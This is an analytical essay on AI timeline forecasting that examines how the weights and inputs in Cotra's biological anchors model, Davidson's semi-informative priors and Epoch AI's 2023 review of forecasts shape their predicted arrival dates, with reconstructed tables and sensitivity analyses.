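Cotra turned the requirement into dates by projecting how much computation a developer could buy. According to Epoch AI, her main assumptions were that the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen about a millionfold, and that after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms reduce the computation needed, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

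The result was the biological anchors curve quoted earlier (8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100). Cotra rounded its median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She published the curves for single anchors as a chart, without a table of yearly values. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky states one value from the curves, a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100 under the evolution anchor. Testing the weights therefore requires reconstructing the curves approximately from the published medians and growth assumptions.

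The reconstruction starts from the spreadsheet's values for 2025, a $1 billion training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It assumes American economic output was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, so spending reaches its ceiling in 2042. The computation each anchor requires falls at the rate Cotra assumed for that anchor.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total fall | Median becomes affordable |
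|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

The last column gives each anchor's median arrival date. The full curves also depend on how uncertain each requirement is. The reconstruction uses the same bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale for all six, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000. That spread is a guess, chosen because it brings the totals close to Cotra's.

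With Epoch AI's list of weights, the reconstruction gives a 9% chance by 2030, 21% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 79% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports Cotra's best guess for 2036 as 18%. The match is close enough to show which weights matter, though individual dates could easily be off by a few years.

### How much the weights matter

The records differ on the weights for the short and long horizons. Swapping these two weights makes the median two years earlier, and larger changes move it further. The next table gives the numbers for a tornado plot, in which each weight goes from 0% to 40% while the others, including the 10% for "more than all of these", keep their ratios.

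| Weight varied | Median at 0% | Median at 40% | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than all of these | 2046.3 | 2074.2 | about 28 years |
| Evolution | 2046.6 | 2061.3 | about 15 years |
| Lifetime | 2051.8 | 2038.2 | about 14 years |
| Short horizon | 2054.9 | 2042.4 | about 12 years |
| Long horizon | 2046.0 | 2053.9 | about 8 years |
| Genome | 2052.0 | 2045.8 | about 6 years |
| Medium horizon | 2054.3 | 2048.8 | about 5 years |

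The medium horizon has the largest weight but the shortest bar, because its curve is close to the average of the others. The weight for "more than all of these" has the longest bar, and it is easy to overlook because it isn't tied to an anchor. Near 2050, each percentage point moved to it from the six anchors delays the median by about five months. The combined curve is shallow there because spending has reached its ceiling and affordable computation grows only about 36% a year, compared with 87% before 2042.

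The blank version of Cotra's spreadsheet also leaves out this 10% weight, starting with equal weights on the six anchors and 0% for anything beyond them. With the reconstruction's other assumptions unchanged, those settings give a median of 2044, six years earlier than Cotra's weights do. About half of the difference comes from leaving out the 10%. The spreadsheet avoids one problem with sliders, because readers enter a complete set of weights before it rescales them.

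Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except the middle one, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. The reconstruction gives a similar result. With 90% on the medium horizon and the usual 10% on "more than all of these", the median is 2047, three years earlier than with Cotra's weights. The high and low anchors largely cancel out at the median, as Alexander says, but they still affect the tails. Removing them lowers the probability of arrival by 2030 from 9% to 4%, because most of the 9% came from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

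The medium and long horizons have medians 19 years apart in the reconstruction, so moving all the weight from one to the other would noticeably change the estimate. Alexander therefore overstates the point when he says that the differences between horizons hardly matter in a forecast that has to cross twelve orders of magnitude. The estimate is stable because Cotra spread her weights fairly evenly on both sides of the middle.

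Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, the lowest of the six. That weight would have to rise to about 80% to produce a median of 2030 if the other weights kept their proportions. It would still have to be 70% if all the remaining weight went to the short-horizon anchor.

Some readers objected to averaging the anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* summarises an April 2020 review in which David Roodman mainly criticised the draft's "ecumenical" approach. A comment on the same page raises another way to combine estimates of one quantity, which is to give more weight to the more precise ones. If the six anchors had equal spreads and were independent measurements, this rule would centre the requirement near 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP and shrink its standard deviation from three orders of magnitude to 1.2. The chance of arrival by 2030 would be close to zero. The mixture suits the anchors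 better because they are competing accounts of what training requires, and disagreement among them is a poor reason for extra confidence in the middle.

### An input that all six anchors share

The weights can explain only part of a twenty-year error. Alexander's explanation in Astral Codex Ten is mostly about effective computation, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. He says Cotra's forecast implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold.

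He took these figures from John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had extended biological anchors to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the following years. In Epoch's data, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, for a combined growth of about 10.7-fold a year, allowing for rounding.

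In the retrospective, 3.6-fold a year is therefore both the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected in effective computation and the growth that Epoch AI measured in computation alone. The spreadsheet's settings for the years after 2025 imply slower growth, between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year depending on the anchor. The expected 3.6 probably includes the rapid increase in spending that Cotra predicted for 2020 to 2025.

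Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by around 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition software. In 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers find it easier to improve a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Astral Codex Ten cites later research showing that the pace differs about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

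Even unadjusted, the study's halving time of 16 months corresponds to an improvement of about 68% a year, far below 200%.

A simple calculation shows how the faster growth affects each anchor. It starts from the 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 needed in 2020 and applies a constant growth rate, without Cotra's limits on spending, prices and algorithms.

| Anchor | Median date at 3.6-fold a year | Median date at 10.7-fold a year |
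|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Each anchor's date moves earlier, cutting the wait from 2020 by almost half. A combined median must lie between the earliest and latest component medians, so no weighting of the six anchors can put it after 2037 in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, it can fall anywhere from 2029 to 2052. A weight sweep done in 2020 would have used curves like those on the left and could not have shown that all of them were too late. It might have reached 2031, but only by moving weight towards the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which would have been the wrong correction.

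Crox's recalculation supports the same conclusion. When he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the AGI estimate moved to 2030. But Davidson's model includes AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra's forecast left out, so part of the shift may come from that difference.

Changing shared inputs can also move the forecast later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament. The tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the mid-2020s and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. With their inputs and Cotra's weights, the probability by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. Their spending forecast soon proved too low, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022.

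Changing the inputs to other reasonable-looking values has therefore moved the median by decades in both directions, with the weights unchanged. A tornado plot could have shown this, but only if it varied the inputs over wide enough ranges. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools to change them. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticised the model for treating core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions. Using distributions would have widened every anchor's curve and put more probability on early dates.

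### Does the method at least bound the date?

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and he expected obstacles other than computation. But he argued that the method still helps identify which probabilities are hard to defend. By 2060, he reasoned, developers could afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, so giving transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then would need a good explanation.

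If these bounds come from the method, they should hold under nearly any weights. The table compares them with the reconstruction.

| Date | Range Karnofsky found defensible | Lowest and highest single anchor | With Cotra's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% to 50% | 0% and 84% | 21% |
| 2060 | 25% to 75% | 22% and 99% | 62% |
| 2100 | 33% to 90% | 55% and 100% | 79% |

The lower bounds for 2060 and 2100 are very robust to changes in the weights. The 2060 forecast falls below 25% only if evolution gets about 93% of the weight or "more than all of these" gets about 64%. For 2100, each of the six anchors alone gives a probability above the lower bound, so the forecast falls below it only if "more than all of these" gets about 62% of the weight. Someone that pessimistic doubts the whole approach, not just how the anchors are weighted.

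The 10% lower bound for 2036 is weaker, because it fails if the long-horizon estimate gets more than about two-thirds of the weight, and a person could give it that much without rejecting the method. Karnofsky recognised this, writing that it was hard to imagine developers having enough computation by 2036 if long-horizon tasks turned out to be important.

Karnofsky's upper bounds fail more easily. Putting half the weight on the short horizon raises the 2060 figure to 75%, and putting half on the lifetime anchor raises the 2036 figure to just above 50%. He based the bounds mainly on considerations outside the model. He doubted that 15 years was enough time to assemble the right training data and environments, and he thought claims about such a dramatic event carried a burden of proof.

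The corrected, faster growth rate makes the lower bounds safer, because more computation becomes affordable at every date, but it undermines the upper bounds. At 10.7-fold a year, five of the six anchors reach a 50% chance before 2036, so almost any weighting gives more than a 50% chance that the computation will be affordable by then. Putting the chance of arrival by 2036 below 50% then means assuming obstacles other than computation. The bounding argument was right that dismissing transformative AI was risky, but it offered much less protection against expecting it too late.

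### The dispute over adjusting the spreadsheet

Anyone can edit the spreadsheet, so its users have produced very different dates. Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions had medians of 2090 and 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2036. Another reader recalled setting each parameter to the value that seemed right and getting a median of about 2030.

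A critic objected that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, users probably start with an intuitive date and then look for parameters that produce it. The spreadsheet would then make that date look more rigorous than it is.

The reader replied that, as far as they could remember, working with the model had changed their intuition, not the other way around. They conceded much of the general point, agreeing that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that intuitions keep a central role. But they said a model helps people state their intuitions precisely, refine them and sometimes change them.

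An outsider can't tell whether a particular person settled on the date or the inputs first. But the critic's argument does show that the spreadsheet's output is little independent evidence for a date when the person who favors that date also chose the inputs. The objection applies even more strongly to weights than to growth rates, because a small change to a balanced set of weights is easy to justify and hard to check.

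A reader who accepts Cotra's curves and growth rates can reach 2030 only by putting most of the weight on the lifetime anchor, so anyone who gets there by modest adjustments must have changed the curves. In a separate exchange about the superforecasters' inputs, one commenter said that replacing Cotra's distribution of required computation with one they considered more reasonable was enough to move the median to about 2030. Another person replied that the other inputs then hardly matter, whereas for someone who keeps Cotra's distribution they can move the median from 2050 to 2090. The two disagreed about how much computation transformative AI needs, and that disagreement determined which other inputs each had reason to study.

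Separate inputs can also be checked later without judging anyone's motives. Karnofsky counted being able to discuss each assumption and test it over time among the method's main advantages. Within five years, data on algorithmic progress showed that Cotra's figure was too low. Evidence on the horizon weights has come more slowly and is harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, to argue that a horizon of seconds is too short, because AI could already do most tasks of that length without being transformative. Alexander also doubts that training will need a horizon of years, since people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. Together, these arguments would move weight from the short and long horizons towards the medium one, where it has the least effect on the median.

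## Semi-informative priors: weights that shift as years pass without the event

Cotra set her weights by judgment and made a rough allowance for what had not yet happened. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a formula to make that allowance. He asked what a person should believe about AGI after going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort went into the field and that it has not produced AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of the outside-view models in its review.

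Davidson focused on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 so he could compare his estimate with a 2016 blog post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%. That makes 10% a useful threshold for testing the weights.

### From failed years to a probability

The model extends Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success and assumes nothing about how large that chance is. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years without success, so the chance of success is 1/66 for the following year and 20% over the next 16 years.

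Davidson thought this figure too high because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 years without AGI.

His more general rule has two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how strongly the forecaster holds to that starting view. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

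1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson usually kept v at 1, which gives N a simple meaning, because the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is then exactly 50%. It also simplifies longer forecasts. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

After 64 years without the event, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 16/179 (8.9%) chance that it happens in the next 16 years. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives a 16/1079 (1.5%) chance. Both are below 10%, so any weighted average of them is too.

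Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, which gives 4.2%. He based this range on four comparisons. He thought the most informative was with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures this list leaves out. Notable mathematical conjectures offered the best data, with about 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year, but he thought they had the least in common with AGI.

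He combined these comparisons informally, so the model's main input already depends on unstated weights. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction gives a 2036 figure between 1.6% and 8.9%.

### How failure changes the weights

Suppose a forecaster gives the rules that start at 1/100 and 1/1000 a weight of 0.5 each as of 1956. By 2020 those weights are out of date, because the two rules gave different probabilities to 64 years without the event. With one virtual success, a rule that starts at 1/N gives n failures in a row a probability of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For 64 failures, that is 99/163, or 61%, under the first rule and 999/1063, or 94%, under the second.

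The update formula given earlier lowers the first weight to 0.39 and raises the second to 0.61. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5% = 4.4%. If the forecaster had left both weights at 0.5, it would have been 5.2%.

Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but found that skipping it produces contradictions. In his example, a person gives equal weight to two theories about a button, one in which each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and one in which it never makes a sound. This person must think there is at least a 50% chance that three presses are all silent. But if the weights never change, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and the chance of three silent presses is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

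The initial weights must exclude the evidence used in the update. If a forecaster has already lowered the weight on the 1/100 rule because AGI has not arrived, applying the formula would count the same 64 years twice. For the same reason, Cotra's weights couldn't serve as initial weights here.

The update has its largest effect when one possibility is that AGI can never be built. Davidson tested an initial weight of 20% on impossibility, with the remaining 80% on a single rule.

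| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight on impossibility | Weight on impossibility by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

The third column rises and then falls. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving each year should be so surprised by 64 years without it that they now consider impossibility the most likely explanation. Davidson took the large update in the bottom row as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

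### Davidson's weights on three kinds of trial

As alternatives to a one-year trial, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had done, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Both were growing fast, so these definitions fit more trials into the years before 2036. He assumed 11% annual growth for researchers, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036 and spending on the largest training run to reach between $100 million and $100 billion.

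| Kind of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table shows the chances of AGI by 2036. The last column starts the count around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, or even later for computation. The later start removes most of the failed trials.

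Davidson then combined the three kinds of trial with some weight on impossibility and updated the weights on the absence of AGI.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
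| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set all four weights by intuition and published an online tool that lets readers enter their own. The range from 1% to 18% reflects changes in the first-trial probability, the starting date and the growth forecasts as well as the weights, so it does not measure sensitivity to the weights alone.

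The update changes the central forecast only slightly. The central weights in 2020, inferred from the probability of 64 years of failure under each rule, are roughly 33% on calendar years, 26% on researcher effort, 28% on computation and 13% on impossibility. Each is within about four percentage points of the weight Davidson initially set.

### Which choice matters most

The next table changes one choice at a time from a baseline of calendar-year trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a 1956 start.

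| Choice varied | Range | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% |
| Kind of trial | calendar years to computation | 4% to 15% |
| Start of the count | 1945 to 2000 | 4.1% to 4.8% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 3.6% to 4.2% |

Davidson considers the first-trial probability the most important input. It changes the result sixfold within his preferred range, and from 0.5% to 12% across the widest range (1/3000 to 1/50) he thought anyone could easily defend. The kind of trial changes the result by a smaller factor, less than fourfold, but by more percentage points, partly because he gives a late start half the weight in his central figure for computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the model, treats the historical comparisons and the upward adjustment from the other kinds of trial together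 as the model's most important part.

Whether the forecast reaches 10% depends heavily on the weights given to the kinds of trial. If only calendar years count as trials, it reaches 10% only when the first-trial probability is at least 1/81, which is above Davidson's preferred range. Weighting his three central figures equally gives 9%. The forecast reaches 10% if computation has a weight of at least 0.44 and the other two kinds split the rest equally. Someone who believes that computation drives AI progress could easily give it that much weight, so two people who accept all of Davidson's central figures could still disagree about whether Karnofsky's estimate was reasonable.

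Very early starting dates lower the estimate only moderately if ancient years, when technology advanced far more slowly, count for less than modern ones. The central 4.2% fell to about 3% when Davidson scaled each year since 5000 BC by population, economic growth or technological progress, compared with 0.2% when every year counts as a full trial.

### What more years of failure cannot settle

Years without AGI shift the weights slowly between rules that all put its arrival late. If two rules start with equal weights, the number of such years needed to cut the more optimistic rule's weight from a half to a quarter depends on how early the rules put AGI's arrival.

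| Rules compared | Failed years needed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 25 |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 282 |
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | about 2,850 |

The 64 years without AGI to 2020 lower the weight on the 1/10 rule against the 1/100 rule from 50% to 17%. They move the weights on the last pair only to 49% and 51%, because the probability of no AGI in that period was above 90% under both rules. Another 16 years without AGI, to the end of 2036, would lower the weight on the 1/100 rule against the 1/1000 rule from 39% to 37%.

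Some of the disagreement would remain however long AGI failed to appear. The weight on the 1/100 rule would never drop below 9%, because after enough years without AGI the two rules give almost the same chance for the next year, so further years without it no longer favour either rule.

A rule can also keep its weight if its count of failures starts late. Davidson paired each of several rules with the central calendar-year rule at equal weights. The weight on his most optimistic computation rule with a 1956 start fell from 50% to 23% by 2020. Another computation rule starts counting only when a training run exceeds 10²¹ FLOP, a level that developers had passed by a factor of about 300. Few failures counted against this rule, so it lost no weight, although it gave a higher chance of AGI by 2036 than most of the others.

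The long record of failure is therefore better evidence against high forecasts than for very low ones. With calendar years counted from 1956 and one virtual success, it limits the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 20%, even for someone whose initial estimate was as high as the one in Laplace's rule. Davidson concluded that a probability below about 5% has to come mainly from the first-trial probability, meaning a belief, held before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

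### The objection to a "first trial"

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model's prior "useless". The reader argued that no clear-cut event counts as the first trial, so nobody can give it a sensible probability, and that this probability would have no bearing on later trials anyway.

Davidson's report had already answered a similar objection, that AI research is not a series of independent attempts. His forecasts do not depend on the length of a trial, because he chose the first-trial probability to match a judgment about a longer period. A value of 1/300 per year means a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research. Dividing the century into months gives more trials with a smaller chance each, but the same forecast.

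He also tested versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success in the first few years very unlikely. He kept the chance over the first century at 25%, and the 2036 figure rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. This more realistic account of research changed the forecast by less than a factor of two.

This reply deals well with the definition of a trial, but the 25% is still just as subjective. The versions agree so closely only because the forecaster has no idea how many of the achievements are still missing. In Davidson's example, which uses Laplace's rule, a single achievement still missing after 64 years has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If three independent ones are known to be missing, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.8%. Knowing that most of the work was finished could instead raise the forecast.

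The model deliberately leaves out this kind of evidence, and the effect of omitting it has grown since 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central figure for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. Under the calendar-year rule alone, it would drop from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because fewer years remain.

Epoch AI measured 3.6-fold yearly growth in training computation. At that rate, computation grew in the five years to 2025 by nearly two-thirds of the orders of magnitude that Davidson's central forecast had projected over sixteen years. Under his computation rules, all of that growth would count as failed trials, regardless of what the resulting systems could do.

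## Eight Epoch staff members weight the same five models

Cotra and Davidson each set their own weights, so each forecast reflects one person's judgment. In January 2023, Epoch AI published *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), which collects ten forecasts. Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how much they trusted each one, and their ratings show how far people can differ about the same models. The review lists each person's weights, so anyone can recompute the combined forecast with each of the eight sets.

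The dates are now outdated. The review's combined models gave a median of 2089, decades later than the estimates that Scott Alexander called current in 2026.

### Five models and five judgments

Five of the ten forecasts come from explicit models. Two of them are biological anchors and semi-informative priors.

The other three models had less influence. The insights-based model starts from a guess at what share of the discoveries needed for AI has already been made, and assumes that new ones keep arriving at the steady rate seen since 1945. The whole brain emulation model simulates when there will be enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a sufficiently detailed brain scan and the neuroscience to interpret the scan, then takes the latest of the four dates. The phase transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's research into how many times the economy doubled between past jumps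 to a much faster mode of production. To turn that into a date for TAI, the user also has to assume how likely AI is to cause the next jump.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
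| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Insights-based | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Epoch AI's combination | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | | |

The other five forecasts are judgments by people who did not have to follow any one model. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, and 738 of the 4,271 it contacted replied. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had combined the predictions of 314 users by October 2022. Samotsvety contributed forecasts from eight of its members, and the last two judgments are the personal views of Cotra and Karnofsky.

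| Judgment | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
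| Epoch AI's combination | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | | |

Epoch AI used a mixture to combine the models' gamma curves and geometric pooling to combine the judgments' curves. It published the calculation as a notebook. According to issue 7 of *Future Matters*, a newsletter on long-term risks, Epoch AI's website also let readers enter their own weights and see the resulting forecast.

### Why the table does not reproduce the published average

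Applying the average weights to the models' tabulated probabilities gives 6.3% by 2030, 28.9% by 2050 and 51.1% by 2100. Epoch AI's figures are 8%, 27% and 54%, a difference of about two to three percentage points at each date.

The weights account for little of the difference. The eight respondents' weights average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, while the review lists 0.50 and 0.16. Using the plain averages for all five models changes each total by less than one point.

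The fitted curves are a more likely cause. No model in the table gives more than 8% by 2030, so a mixture with half its weight on lower figures can't reach 8% unless some of the fitted curves are higher than the table's values. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three given points. In the simplest gamma curve, the chance of arrival in each year, if it hasn't happened yet, is constant. If that curve starts in 2023 and matches the biological anchors figure of 47% by 2050, it gives 15% by 2030 and 84% by 2100, compared with 8% and 78% in the table. Errors like these would raise the combined forecast for 2030 and 2100, the two dates where Epoch AI's figures are higher than the plain calculation.

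### One forecast for each respondent

The next table shows the mixture recomputed from the tabulated probabilities, using each respondent's weights on all five models. Two sets of weights add up to 0.99 or 1.01 because of rounding, so the calculation rescales them to add up to one.

| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | Weight on semi-informative priors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
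| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.2% | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 26% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 7.4% | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.2% | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 4.9% | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 6.8% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 6.2% | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 6.1% | 28% | 49% |

The eight staff members' forecasts for 2030 differ by only 2.5 percentage points because the five models all give low probabilities, from 1% to 8%. The spread grows to 25 points by 2050 and 36 by 2100.

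The median arrival date falls before 2100 for respondents 1, 3 and 6. For respondent 3 it is no later than about 2066, where a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures crosses 50%. Respondent 5 reaches only 33% by 2100, so the median is far later. Respondents 7 and 8 reach 48.5% and 49.5% by 2100, just under 50%. Epoch AI's fitted curves put the average forecast for 2100 about three percentage points above the tabulated values, and a difference of that size would probably move both medians before 2100.

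Nearly all of this spread comes from how strongly respondents preferred the inside view or the outside view. Epoch AI noted that this was the main difference between respondents, and that all of them gave most of the weight to biological anchors and semi-informative priors combined. It described the staff as divided between people who weighted the two views equally and people who favoured the inside view. Respondent 5 did neither, giving 79% of the weight to the three outside-view models.

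Because the disagreement is mostly about two models, breakeven weights for those two alone are a useful summary.

| Claim | Breakeven weight on biological anchors |
|---|---|
| Median before 2100 | 0.52 |
| At least 25% by 2050 | 0.39 |
| At least 10% by 2030 | none |

Five of the eight respondents' combined forecasts exceed the first breakeven if the other three models are left out and the remaining weights rescaled. Only three do with all five models included, because the insights-based and phase transitions models give low probabilities for 2100, and respondent 7 puts 30% of the weight on them and respondent 8 puts 20%. Seven respondents' forecasts exceed the second breakeven. With all five models, respondent 4's forecast drops to just under 25%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

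The average respondent is close to the first threshold. If the weight on biological anchors changes while the other four models keep their average proportions, the median falls before 2100 at any weight above about 0.48, and the average weight was 0.50. The published median of 2089 is therefore quite sensitive to small changes in the weights, and more so because the combined curve is so flat. Epoch AI's combined probability rises from 50% to 54% between 2089 and 2100, or less than 0.4 points a year. Moving one percentage point of weight from semi-informative priors to biological anchors adds nearly 0.6 points to the probability at those dates, which makes the median about a year and a half earlier.

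### Does the pooling rule matter more than the weights?

Epoch AI warned that the combined model forecast was sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The review already uses two aggregation methods, so the obvious way to test this is to apply geometric pooling to the models too.

| Calculation | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, average weights | 6.3% | 29% | 51% |
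| Geometric pooling, average weights | 5.8% | 24% | 51% |
| Mixture, lowest respondent | 4.9% | 16% | 33% |
| Mixture, highest respondent | 7.4% | 41% | 69% |

In this comparison, the 2050 figure depends more on whose weights are used than on the pooling rule, contrary to the warning. Changing the respondent can move the figure by 25 points, while changing the rule moves it by five. Geometric pooling changes no respondent's own 2050 forecast by much more than five points, and the same three respondents have a median before 2100 under either rule.

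The two rules agree for 2100 because the main models give nearly opposite odds. Biological anchors gives about 3.5 to 1 in favour of arrival by then, and semi-informative priors gives 4 to 1 against. For 2050, biological anchors gives close to even odds and most of the others give odds strongly against arrival, so averaging the odds geometrically lowers the result.

The warning is better justified for late dates. Suppose that in some distant year the fitted curve for biological anchors has reached 99.9% and the other models together give 40%. With half the weight on each, the mixture gives 70%. Geometric pooling gives 96%, because odds of 999 to 1 outweigh the other models' odds of 2 to 3. Geometric pooling of Epoch AI's curves would therefore probably reach 90% centuries before the mixture does. That sensitivity is partly an artefact of the gamma curve fitted to biological anchors, which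 leaves out the 10% probability that Cotra held in reserve.

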